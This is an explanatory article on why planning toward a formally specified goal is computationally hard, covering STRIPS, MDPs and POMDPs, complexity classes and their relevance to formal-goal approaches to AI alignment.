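# The computational intractability of planning toward a formally specified outcome for the world

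## What must be computed to bring about a formally defined outcome

Planning toward a formally specified outcome means computing which actions will make the world turn out well, as judged by a mathematical definition fixed in advance. The problem has two inputs. A *formal goal* is a mathematical definition that assigns a value to every possible course of the world, using a *utility function* that gives each outcome a number. A *world model* describes how the world's state changes with actions and what the agent (whoever or whatever is acting) observes. Together these determine which actions are best. For many versions of the problem, computer scientists have shown that no fast method finds those actions in every case, and for some versions that no method does. Some of these results rest on assumptions that nearly everyone in the field accepts but nobody has proved.

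Researchers in operations research and artificial intelligence have long studied this problem. Some AI safety researchers took it up because they want to define a desirable outcome mathematically and have a machine bring it about. Tamsin Leake, co-founder of Orthogonal, a European non-profit that researches alignment (how to get AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue), calls this formal-goal alignment. It requires writing a formal goal that leads to good worlds when a machine pursues it, and building a machine that does pursue it. Orthogonal's main candidate for the goal is QACI, which defines good outcomes through a long hypothetical process of reflection. Other researchers, including Vanessa Kosoy, have their own candidates.

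Leake wants the goal to be entirely mathematical because a learning system may rebuild its own concepts, and a goal that refers to one of those concepts could then come to refer to something else. A goal passes the test if an oracle with unlimited computing power would take desirable actions when given it. Someone must then design a machine with limited computing power that acts well enough. Critics doubt that anyone can express morality in a formula at all, but even if someone did, the problem of designing that machine would remain.

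### The task as a formula

Write w for a complete course of the world up to the *horizon*, the number of steps over which outcomes count, which may be infinite. Write U(w) for the utility of that course, and π for a *policy*, a rule that says which action to take after each possible history of observations. The world model supplies P(w | π), the probability that the world takes course w if the agent follows π. The task is then to find

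π* = argmax over π of Σ_w P(w | π) · U(w)

The planner computes the expected utility of every policy and chooses the policy with the highest. A policy's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of all courses of the world, each weighted by that course's probability under the policy.

Applying the formula requires searching over policies, predicting the consequences of each one, and evaluating the utility of each consequence. These computations are nested, so with N policies, M courses of the world, and k steps per evaluation of U, computing the formula literally takes about N · M · k steps. In *Indirect decision theory*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered nearly the same quantity for single actions, with utility defined as his own verdict after idealized reflection. He thought a superintelligent system was unlikely to simply compute it for every action and take the best,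 since such a system might also have to think about how to think.

Most of the hardness results concern a special case, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out for AI researchers. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a planning problem with chance in which the agent sees the full state. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. The utility of a course of the world is the sum of its rewards. Over an infinite horizon the sum usually includes a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1 by which the weight of a reward shrinks with each step of delay:

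U(w) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent sees only signals about the state. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) describes an MDP as the special case in which each state has its own unmistakable signal. Since the agent in a POMDP does not know which state the world is in, it keeps a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the possible states. Kaelbling and her colleagues give the example of a corridor of four cells, where the third cell is the goal and the other three look alike. The agent is equally likely to start in any of those three. When it tries to step east, it moves east with probability 0.9 and west with probability 0.1. Not seeing the goal after a step also gives the agent information about where it is. After one step east without seeing the goal, the probabilities for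 cells 1, 2 and 4 are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74.

A sum of rewards is a special case of a formal goal, which can assign any value to any whole history. A planner that could handle every formal goal could also handle sums of rewards, so any hardness result for sums of rewards also applies to the general task.

### Why trying every policy fails

The obvious way to use the formula is to list the policies and compare them. The list is finite if the horizon is finite and there are finitely many actions and observations. It can also leave out policies that randomize, because some deterministic policy always achieves the maximum, as *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) notes. The problem with this procedure is that the list can still be very long.

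A policy for a partly hidden world has the shape of a tree. The first action stands at the root, one branch leaves it for each observation that might follow, and at the end of each branch stands the next action. With two possible observations, a policy for three steps has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 nodes. Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2007), in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*, give the general count. With |O| observations (two or more) and horizon h, the tree has (|O|^h − 1)/(|O| − 1) nodes. Each node can hold any of |A| actions, so the number of policies is

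|A|^((|O|^h − 1)/(|O| − 1))

The number of policies grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. With 2 actions and 2 observations, there are 2^7 = 128 policies at horizon 3, 2^31 (about 2 billion) at horizon 5, and 2^1023, a 308-digit number, at horizon 10. A computer that tested a billion policies a second would take about two seconds to test them all at horizon 5 and about 290 years at horizon 6.

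Even one policy can be too big to write down. A policy tree for 50 steps, with two possible observations at each step, has about 10^15 nodes, so storing it at one byte per action would take about a petabyte.

A problem can have a very large number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. The number of routes across a road map grows exponentially, but a navigation program finds the shortest one quickly without listing them all. Aras and colleagues found a similar shortcut for policies. They describe a policy by the sequences of actions and observations it permits, and there are far fewer sequences than policies. With 2 actions and 2 observations, there are 699,050 sequences at horizon 10. Their method solved a standard multi-agent test problem in 72 seconds, while the best earlier method had taken several hours. But that problem had a horizon of only four steps, and the number of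 sequences roughly quadruples with each additional step.

Whether any algorithm can avoid the exponential growth altogether is a question about all possible algorithms, including those nobody has thought of.

### The classes of difficulty

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory that an algorithm needs as the input grows. An algorithm runs in *polynomial* time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. It runs in *exponential* time if the number of steps grows no faster than 2 raised to some fixed power of n, such as 2^n.

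| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that an algorithm solves in polynomial time | What is the length of the shortest route between two towns on this map? |
| NP | Problems where an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time | Can some setting of these yes/no variables make this logical formula true? (This is SAT.) |
| PSPACE | Problems that an algorithm solves with polynomial memory, however long it takes | In this half-played game of Hex on an n × n board, can the player to move force a win? |
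| EXP | Problems that an algorithm solves in exponential time | The same question for chess on an n × n board |
| NEXP | Problems where an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time, the solution itself being perhaps exponentially long | Can a team whose members cannot share what they see reach a given expected reward by a given deadline? |
| Undecidable | Problems that no algorithm solves, whatever time and memory it has | Will this program ever stop? |

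(Strictly, the classes contain yes-or-no questions, so the route example should ask whether a route shorter than some given length exists. The difference rarely matters.)

Each class from P to NEXP contains the one before it. An algorithm with polynomial memory can solve any NP problem by trying each candidate solution in turn, reusing the same memory. A machine with polynomial memory can pass through only exponentially many configurations before it repeats one, so any problem it can solve is solvable in exponential time.

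Whether each class is strictly larger than the one before is mostly an open question. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that enough extra time always lets a machine solve more problems, so P differs from EXP. NP differs from NEXP for a similar reason. At least one class in the chain from P through NP and PSPACE to EXP must therefore be strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved which. A proof that a planning problem is EXP-hard or NEXP-hard rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, while a proof that it is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard rules one out only if P differs from that class, as is commonly believed.

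In William Gasarch's three polls of researchers, the share who expected P and NP to differ rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, according to *Guess Which Way?* (2024). Among respondents whom Gasarch judged to have thought hard about the question, the 2019 share was 99%. P is even more likely to differ from PSPACE, since that would follow if P differs from NP, but a proof is still far off. Ryan Williams showed in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) that any computation of t steps can be done with about √(t log t) memory. Some problems solvable in linear memory therefore take nearly n² steps. This was the first polynomial gap of its kind for a general model of computation, but separating P from PSPACE would require a lower bound on steps that exceeds every fixed power of n.

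In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture is that no polynomial-size arrangement of additions and multiplications computes the permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant with every minus sign turned into a plus. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, theorists had regarded this as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that software had checked Anthropic's proof line by line, but no human mathematician had. Even if both proofs stand, P versus NP remains open. Varun Kanade of Oxford, cited by Zhang (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, thinks settling that question will take new methods. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠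 VNP* reports that Aaronson, however, feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off.

### What a hardness result covers

A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class can be translated quickly into it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. A *PSPACE-hard* problem is thus at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory, and computer scientists believe that it needs more than polynomial time. Because of these translations, a fast algorithm for a single PSPACE-complete planning problem would also give fast algorithms for Hex and thousands of other problems that people have worked on for decades.

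These hardness results rule out only an algorithm that is fast on every instance, and most instances may still be easy. SAT is NP-complete, but Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* quotes an interview in which Williams says that engineers solve it "all the time in practice" to verify hardware and software. In the worst case, nobody knew a method much faster than 2^n. The same article reports OpenAI's claim, unconfirmed when the article appeared, that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast the time for such problems must grow. A refutation would not put SAT in P, because a running time can grow faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential.

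Hardness theorems concern the worst case over many possible worlds, but a planner faces only one. A single fixed problem has no complexity in the technical sense, because some short program prints its answer. Somebody still has to find that program, and a hardness theorem rules out a general method that finds such a program quickly for every problem that can be written in the same language. The theorems leave open whether the actual world, paired with some actual formal goal, is one of the easy cases. A designer who wants a guarantee before switching the machine on would need a separate argument that it is.

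The difficulty of a planning problem also depends on how it is described, because theorists measure running time against the length of the input. A hundred yes/no variables can describe 2^100 states, about 10^30. No one could write out a table of them, but a page of rules about how the variables affect one another may define the whole system. Such a *succinct representation* is exponentially shorter than the table. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states therefore counts as fast if the input is the table, but exponentially slow if the input is the page of rules. The same applies to the planning horizon, since a million steps takes only seven digits to write. Any formal goal for the world would have to come with a succinct description, so the results for succinct descriptions are the relevant ones.

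### Starting from an unlimited computer

Despite these obstacles, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has defended beginning with a goal that only an unlimited computer could pursue. In this approach, called *unbounded analysis*, researchers first work out which program would solve the problem with unlimited computing power, then turn to real computers.

Yudkowsky uses chess as his model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because one move does not follow necessarily from another as each step does in a calculation. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the tree of all legal continuations, which is finite because the drawing rules end every game. No computer can run that program, so Shannon also described one that looks a limited number of moves ahead and scores the resulting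 positions by counting pieces. Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov took another 47 years and several new ideas. On Yudkowsky's account, Poe lacked the idea of a search tree, and faster machinery would not have helped him. Yudkowsky argues that people who cannot write the program for an unlimited computer do not yet understand what the work consists of, and he thinks alignment is at that stage. He cites Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an agent defined for unlimited computing power, as an example of how such a definition can help, because it let researchers state exactly how a powerful reward maximizer would go wrong.

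The objection is that we may learn little from such a definition about any program that can run, and the chess example supports this too. Shannon's full search provably plays perfectly, but the proof does not apply to the piece-counting program, which maximizes a different quantity. Likewise, Leake's oracle test concerns the exact maximum of expected utility, whereas a real machine will stop short of that maximum or maximize an estimate that contains errors. Yudkowsky also concedes that mistakes go unnoticed longer because nobody can run the code, and that it is easy to assume away the difficult part. His example is an agent that checks its successor by simulating it exactly, which works only if the successor is smaller than the agent.

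Deep Blue won without any proof that it played optimally, so a program can get good results without that guarantee. The main reason for wanting a proof beforehand is that a machine acting on the whole world may not get a second attempt, whereas a chess program can lose a thousand games while its engineers improve it. The alignment organisation Sequent, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), would ideally have a theoretical proof of safety before anyone builds a superintelligence, but expects to "settle well short of this ideal".

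## Planning when the world is fully visible

In the easiest version of the planning problem, each action has one known result, the agent knows the starting state, and the formal goal is a simple condition. A course of the world has utility 1 if it reaches a state that meets the condition, and 0 otherwise. Even this version is PSPACE-complete when the description of the world is succinct.

### STRIPS planning

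Researchers often write such problems in a language called STRIPS, named after a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971. A STRIPS problem consists of a list of facts (each true or false in any state), a list of operators (the available actions), a starting state, and a goal that requires some facts to be true and perhaps others to be false. Each operator has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can use it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. All other facts stay the same.

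*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) gives an example with three toy blocks. Block C starts on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Twelve facts describe the situation, such as "C is on A" and "nothing is on B". The operator that moves C from A to the table has two preconditions, that C is on A and that nothing is on C. Its effects are that C is on the table and no longer on A, and that nothing is on A. The shortest plan has three steps: move C to the table, move B onto C, and move A onto B.

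In this style, b blocks require b² + b facts and b³ − b² operators, so 100 blocks require 10,100 facts and 990,000 operators. A computer can easily store these, but it could never store a list of all the arrangements of 100 blocks. If it could, planning would mean finding a path through a graph, like finding a route on a road map. Helmert (2009) points out in *Computational complexity of classical planning* that the known algorithms take time polynomial in the size of that graph, not in the length of the description.

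### A short problem with a very long plan

Some STRIPS problems can be solved only by plans exponentially longer than the problem. Bäckström and Jonsson (2014), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, build one from a binary counter. The problem has n facts, x₁ to xₙ, which are the digits of a binary number, and n operators. Operator aᵢ requires xᵢ to be false and all the lower digits to be true. It makes xᵢ true and all the lower digits false, which adds 1 to the number. All the facts start false, and the goal is to make them all true.

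With three facts, the state goes from 000 through 001, 010, 011, 100, 101 and 110 to 111, and the plan is a₁, a₂, a₁, a₃, a₁, a₂, a₁. Only one operator is available in each state, so this is the only plan. With n facts, the plan has 2^n − 1 steps, so each additional fact roughly doubles the time needed to carry it out. With 60 facts, the problem description still fits on a few pages, but an agent taking a billion steps a second would need about 36.5 years to carry out the plan.

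The plan can be just as long when each operator changes only one fact. Bäckström and Jonsson show this with a second counter, which has 2n operators and uses a code in which consecutive numbers differ in a single digit. In an earlier paper, *Limits for Compact Representation of Plans*, they write that the shortest plan can be exponentially long in practice and that a planning language can seldom avoid this.

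An agent can carry out the counter's plan without writing it out, by following the instruction "use whichever operator is available", and any agent that always knew its next step could likewise start without a full plan. But Bäckström and Jonsson prove that in general even the first step is hard to find, including when a plan is certain to exist. They translate any SAT formula into a STRIPS problem that always has a plan. The first action commits the agent either to showing that the formula can be true or to showing that it cannot. In the first case, the agent sets the variables and checks each clause of the formula. In the second, a counter runs through all 2^n settings, and the agent must identify a false clause for each one. Only the correct commitment can lead to the goal, so a fast method for finding the first action would also solve SAT quickly, and P would equal NP.

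### Bylander's theorem

Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. The first part of the proof is an algorithm that needs little memory. A plan that visits the same state twice contains a loop that can be cut out, so with n facts the shortest plan has fewer than 2^n steps. To check whether the agent can get from state S to state T within N steps, the algorithm tries every possible halfway state M, checking whether the agent can get from S to M within N/2 steps and from M to T within another N/2. It checks each half the same way, and after about n halvings it reaches single steps, which it can check directly.

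The algorithm stores only a few states at a time for each halving, so its memory grows as the square of the number of facts. For 60 facts it needs a couple of kilobytes. Its running time is far worse, since it may try 2^60 halfway states at each of 60 levels, with two checks for each, which comes to about 2^3660 checks. A search that recorded every state it visited would take about 2^60 steps, but would also need to store about 2^60 states.

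The other half of the proof shows that STRIPS can imitate any computer with polynomial memory. The computer is a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model in which a head moves along a tape of squares. At each step a fixed set of rules determines which symbol the head writes, which way it moves, and which internal state the machine enters. Bylander uses one group of facts for the symbol on each square and another for the position of the head and the machine's internal state. Suppose a rule applies when the machine is in state q and reads x, and has it write y, move right and enter state q′. For each square of the tape, this rule becomes three operators:

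1. If the head is at this square in state q, and the square holds x, record that the rule is under way here and delete the head's position.
2. If the rule is under way and the square holds x, replace x with y.
3. If the rule is under way and the square holds y, place the head on the next square in state q′ and delete the record.

Another operator makes the fact "accept" true when the machine stops with the answer yes, and that fact is the goal. A plan therefore exists exactly when the machine stops with the answer yes. A machine with ten internal states, two symbols and 1,000 squares has about 10^305 possible configurations, but its translation needs at most 60,000 operators.

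The planner has almost nothing to decide here, because the machine's rules fix each next step. The problem is hard because the planner must predict where a long chain of simple changes will end. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* (Rintanen, 2001) uses the same idea to show that a planning problem can be PSPACE-hard when the agent has only one possible action. The agent then has only one possible policy, so the whole difficulty is in working out how well that policy performs.

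### Which restrictions make planning easier

Bylander also studied how much the operators must be restricted to make planning easier. Planning is still as hard as in the general case when each operator has at most two preconditions and two effects, since no operator in his proof has more. The table gives the main cases.

| Limit on the operators | Deciding whether a plan exists | What the limit rules out |
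|---|---|---|
| Two preconditions and two effects | PSPACE-complete | Nothing that matters for the difficulty |
| Two preconditions and one effect | PSPACE-complete | Changing two facts at once |
| One precondition and one effect | NP-hard, exact class unknown | Also actions that need two things at once |
| Effects only make facts true | NP-complete | Moving, undoing or using up anything |
| One effect, and preconditions only require facts to be true | In P | Actions that depend on something being absent, and changing two facts at once |
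| One precondition, and a fixed number of goal facts | In P | Actions that need two things at once, and goals with many parts |
| No preconditions | In P | Actions that depend on earlier actions |

If operators can only make facts true, a plan needs no more steps than there are facts. A proposed plan can therefore be checked quickly, so deciding whether a plan exists is in NP. The problem is still NP-complete, because making one fact true can block an operator that needs it to be false. Bylander encodes SAT with two facts per variable, one for choosing "true" and one for choosing "false", and making either fact true blocks the operator for the other. The restriction rules out spending money, burning fuel or moving a block, because each of these makes some fact false.

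Planning is in P when each action has one effect and no action requires a fact to be false, because the planner can first make facts true and then make the unwanted ones false. Bylander notes that a slightly modified version of the blocks problem fits this case, since one can always unstack every block and then build the towers from the table up.

The result in the second row of the table came later. *Limitations of Acyclic Causal Graphs for Planning* (Jonsson, Jonsson and Lööw, 2013) showed that planning with one effect and at most two preconditions is PSPACE-complete. Bylander had guessed that a fixed limit on preconditions would make this problem easier than PSPACE. The paper also proved PSPACE-completeness for problems where the influences between facts run in one direction only, so that changing a fact never disturbs the facts it depends on. Researchers had used that structure to break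 planning problems into parts. If each variable can also be moved from any of its values to any other, deciding whether a plan exists is in P, but deciding whether one exists within a given number of steps is still PSPACE-complete. This extra condition excludes permanent damage, which a planner for the real world would have to account for.

The third row is still open. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) used a SAT solver to look for problems of this kind whose shortest plans are very long. The longest has 29 steps with five facts (32 possible states) and 39 steps with six facts (64 possible states). The six-fact result took about two weeks of computing. Two of the researchers had earlier conjectured that the shortest plans never become exponentially long, which would put the problem in NP, but they have no proof.

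Finding the shortest or lowest-cost STRIPS plan is also PSPACE-complete, according to *Time and Space Bounds for Planning*, and some cases that are easy when any plan will do become hard. Bylander shows that even when operators have no preconditions, deciding whether a plan of at most k steps exists is NP-complete once operators can have two effects.

Bylander concluded that any interesting domain needs operators that have several preconditions and can make facts true as well as false, so the restrictions that guarantee fast planning also exclude most of the problems one would want to solve. He did not consider this conclusive, because he had found that most problems were easy under certain assumptions about how they arise. Practical planners today solve many large problems.

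### Adding chance

Suppose now that actions have uncertain results but the agent still sees the full state, so that the problem is an MDP. If the MDP comes as a table of states, planning remains easy. The standard method starts at the deadline and works backwards. It computes a *value function*, the expected future utility from each state, first with one step left, then with two, and so on:

V_k(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′) ]

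Here V_k(s) is the value of state s with k steps left, r(s, a) is the reward for action a in that state, and V₀ is zero everywhere.

A sand-castle problem from *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) shows how this works. The agent wants a castle, and can either try to build it or dig a moat first. Digging succeeds with probability 1/2. Building succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there is none. With one step left, the chance of getting a castle is therefore 1/2 with a moat and 1/4 without. With two steps left and no moat, digging first gives ½ · ½ + ½ · ¼ = 3/8. Trying to build at once, and again if that fails, gives ¼ + ¾ · ¼ = 7/16, so the agent should skip the moat.

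The backward calculation finds the best policy without listing every policy. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, there are 10^100,000 ways to assign an action to every state at every step, but the calculation takes only about a billion multiplications. It works because the agent sees the state and the utility is a sum of rewards, so the best action depends only on the present state and the time left. If a formal goal depends on the whole history, such as whether anybody ever broke a promise, the state must also include the relevant history, which makes the table larger.

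Linear programming also solves infinite-horizon problems in polynomial time. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that all these table versions are P-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems in P, so adding more processors probably cannot speed them up dramatically. Parallel machines can solve the same problems very fast when each action has only one possible outcome.

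"Polynomial" here assumes that the horizon is not much larger than the table. The backward calculation takes one round per step, so a horizon written as a 30-digit number would require about 10^30 rounds. Pérez, Shirmohammadi and colleagues proved in *On the complexity of value iteration* that computing an optimal policy is EXP-complete when the horizon is given in binary, even for an MDP in a table, so no general shortcut exists.

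### The same problem described by rules

An MDP can also be written as a set of rules. Littman and colleagues describe each action with a small decision tree for each fact, which gives the probability that the fact will be true after the action. For example, two facts are enough to describe the sand castle's four states. In this succinct form, deciding whether the agent can reach a goal with a given probability is EXP-complete.

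One direction of that result is simple, because an algorithm can write out the exponentially large table and solve it in time polynomial in the table's size. For the other direction, Littman used a game in which two players take turns changing their own yes/no variables, and the first to make a given formula true wins. Deciding whether the first player has a winning strategy is EXP-complete. In the planning problem, the agent is the first player and chance makes the second player's moves. A winning strategy works against any replies, including random ones. If no such strategy exists, some sequence of replies prevents the agent from winning whatever it does, and chance has a nonzero probability of producing that sequence. Deciding whether the agent can be certain of winning therefore also decides whether the first player has a winning strategy.

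Chance makes planning harder here because Bylander's method relies on a plan passing through a single halfway state, as it does in a deterministic world. With chance, a policy must handle every state that could arise by the halfway point. If the policy must finish within polynomially many steps, this extra difficulty disappears and the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is without chance.

The difficulty of planning also depends on what the agent observes, the form of its policy and how compactly the problem is described. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues vary all three in their *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (1997), and the resulting problems need anywhere from logarithmic to exponential memory. The later article *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* states that computing the optimal policy in polynomial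 time is provably impossible when the description is very succinct.

Planning can remain hard even if an agent will accept a nearly optimal policy. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) proved in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that always coming within some constant k of the optimal expected reward is EXP-hard for succinct MDPs.

The proof turns a logic circuit into an MDP. The agent starts at the circuit's output and moves backwards towards its inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. At an OR gate the agent chooses which branch to follow, and at an AND gate the branch is picked by a coin flip. An extra bit of memory handles NOT gates. The agent gets a reward for reaching a 1 and nothing for reaching a 0. If the circuit's output is 1, the agent can choose branches so that every path ends at a 1. If the output is 0, the agent reaches a 0 with probability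 at least 2^−c whatever it does, where c is the number of gates. The reward is 2^(c+k+1), so the expected reward is lower in this case by at least 2^(k+1), which is more than 2k. An algorithm accurate to within k would therefore determine the circuit's output. A short set of rules can describe an exponentially large circuit, and finding the output of a circuit described that way is EXP-complete.

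This result does not rest on any unproved conjecture, because P is known to differ from EXP. One can determine in exponential time whether a given program, run on its own text of length n, answers no within 2^n steps, by running it for that many steps. Suppose a polynomial-time program could also determine this for every input. When run on its own text, padded with enough blank lines that it finishes within the limit, that program would give the wrong answer, since the correct answer is no if it answers yes and yes if it answers no. So no such program exists, and this kind of approximate planning is at least as hard.

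The approximation result is limited by the size of the rewards in its proof. The circuit can be exponentially large, so the rewards can have exponentially many digits, which makes being within k of the optimum a very strict requirement. If all utilities lay between 0 and 1, every policy would be within 1 of the optimum. Scaled down to that range, the proof rules out only extremely fine accuracy. It does not settle whether a planner could quickly find a policy within, say, 0.1 of the best.

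### Why a description of the world must be succinct

The table results assume a table with an entry for every state, and such a table for the whole world could not fit inside the world. If it takes n bits to single out one state of the world, there are about 2^n states, but all the memory in the world can hold at most about n bits. Any complete description would have to consist of rules, as in physics, where a few equations cover an enormous number of states.

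The world does not meet the restrictions on those rules that make planning easy, either. Actions use things up, many need several conditions at once, and some cannot be undone. The world also contains computers, so rules that describe it can express Bylander's machines, limited to the memory of real computers. If a formal goal depends on what a long computation will print, the planner also faces the difficulty of predicting that output.

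A designer could instead group the states into, say, a million kinds of situation and plan with those. The backward calculation would then find the best policy for the simplified model. That policy is also good for the world if the states in each group respond to actions in nearly the same way and have nearly the same utility. The designer would have to go back to the full set of rules to prove that they do.

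## Planning to a deadline when part of the world is hidden

A planner with a table of states and a short deadline can quickly find the best policy if the agent always sees which state it is in. If part of the state is hidden, the same task is PSPACE-complete, even though the table may take little storage. The best action can then depend on everything the agent has done and observed, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

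### Planning over beliefs

Write b(s) for the probability that the agent's belief state gives to state s. When the agent takes action a and then observes o, the rules of probability give its new belief in each state s′:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · [ Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) ] / P(o | a, b)

The sum in brackets is the probability of arriving in s′. The formula multiplies it by the chance of observing o there, then divides by the overall chance of observing o, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

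Kaelbling and colleagues describe a four-cell corridor that illustrates the calculation. When the agent tries to step east, it moves west instead with probability 0.1, and if it tries to move past an end wall, it stays where it is. Suppose the agent has taken one step east without seeing the goal and now takes another.

| Cell | Belief before the step | Probability of arriving there | Belief after not seeing the goal |
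|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 3 (goal) | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.74 |

The agent ends up in cell 1 if it tries to go east from cell 1 or 2 and fails, which has probability 0.1 · 0.10 + 0.1 · 0.45 = 0.055. Not seeing the goal rules out cell 3, so the agent divides the other three probabilities by their total, 0.55.

Once the agent has computed its belief state correctly, it can discard the rest of its history, because no further detail about the past would help it predict the world or earn more reward. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs. The backward calculation for MDPs works on it in principle, but in practice there are too many beliefs. With two actions and two observations, each step can multiply the number of possible beliefs by four, so after 50 steps there may be 4^50, or about 10^30.

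A shortcut would be to act as if the most probable state were the true one. But such an agent would never pay for information, because in a world whose state it already knew, information would be worthless. Suppose a patient has illness A with probability p and illness B otherwise, and a doctor must give one of two drugs. The right drug is worth 10 and the wrong one −20. The doctor can first order a test, which costs 1 and names the right illness 80% of the time. Her three sensible plans have these values:

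- Give drug A at once: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20
- Give drug B at once: 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p
- Test, then give the drug for the illness the test names: 0.8 · 10 − 0.2 · 20 − 1 = 3

If p is 0.6, giving drug A at once is worth −2 and testing first is worth 3. The doctor should test whenever p is between about 0.23 and 0.77. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a POMDP needs no separate category for actions like the test, since in general every action both changes the world and gives the agent information. The planner includes both effects in the same sum.

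The value of each of the three plans is a straight line when plotted against p, and the highest line at each p gives the best achievable value. Likewise, in every POMDP with a deadline, the value of each policy tree is linear in the belief, and the best achievable value is the highest of these. Exact algorithms use this to discard every tree that is not the best for any belief. They build longer trees by choosing a first action and then one of the surviving trees for each possible observation. With 2 actions, 3 observations and 100 surviving trees, the next round has 2 · 100³, or 2 million, candidates.

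Most candidate trees are usually useless, so it would help to generate only the useful ones. Kaelbling and colleagues report that this too is probably impossible to do quickly in general. If an algorithm could do it in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the numbers of useful trees before and after the round, randomized algorithms could solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

### From a logical formula to a planning problem

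Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete when the deadline is short compared with the table. Polynomial memory is enough because an algorithm can go through the tree of actions and observations one branch at a time, keeping only the running totals along the current branch and reusing the memory for the next. It may still have to visit 10^30 branches for a deadline of 50 steps.

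To show that the problem is also PSPACE-hard, they started from *quantified Boolean formulas*. These are logical formulas in which each variable comes with either "for every" or "there is". Take the formula

(x or y) and (not x or not y)

which is true when exactly one of x and y is true. The statement "for every y there is an x that makes the formula true" is correct, since x can always be the opposite of y. The statement "there is an x that makes the formula true for every y" is wrong. Deciding whether such statements are correct is PSPACE-complete, much like deciding who wins a game, because "there is" acts like a player's own move and "for every" like the opponent's.

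Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis turn any such statement into a POMDP:

1. Chance draws one of the formula's clauses (the parts joined by "and"), each with equal probability. The agent does not see which.
2. The variables come up in the order in which the statement lists them. The agent sets each "there is" variable. A fair coin sets each "for every" variable, and the agent sees how it landed.
3. The agent succeeds if the hidden clause is true at the end.

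The agent has to make just one clause true, but because it cannot see which one, it can be sure of success only by making every clause true.

In the example, an agent that sees y before choosing x sets x to the opposite of y and always succeeds. Suppose instead that the agent must choose x first. If it makes x true, the first clause is satisfied, but the second is false if the coin makes y true. The agent therefore fails if the randomly drawn clause was the second and y comes up true, which has probability 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4. Making x false gives the same probability of failure, with the clauses swapped.

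In general, if the statement is correct, some policy always succeeds. If it is wrong, some sequence of coin flips leaves at least one clause false whatever the agent does. With m clauses and k coin flips, the agent therefore fails with probability at least 1/(m · 2^k). Anyone who could tell whether the agent can guarantee success could also tell whether the statement is correct.

The table for this POMDP is small. A state records only the hidden clause, whether that clause is already true, the current variable, and whether that variable is unset, true or false. A formula with 300 clauses and 100 variables needs about 180,000 states. The deadline is also short, at 2n + 2 steps for n variables, as corrected in Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's *Erratum*. But the states don't record how earlier coins landed, so the agent has to remember that, and 50 coins can land in about 10^15 ways.

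If the agent observes nothing, the problem drops to NP-complete. A policy is then a list of actions, short enough to write down and check. This agent will usually do worse than one that observes a little, but its best plan is probably easier to find.

### Unlimited preparation

A designer might try to do the hard computing before switching the agent on, then give it a file of results to consult. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis let the designer compute for as long as she likes, with full knowledge of the world model and the goal. The file must have polynomial length, and the agent must choose each action using polynomial time and memory. They conclude that most likely no such scheme can produce optimal behaviour in general.

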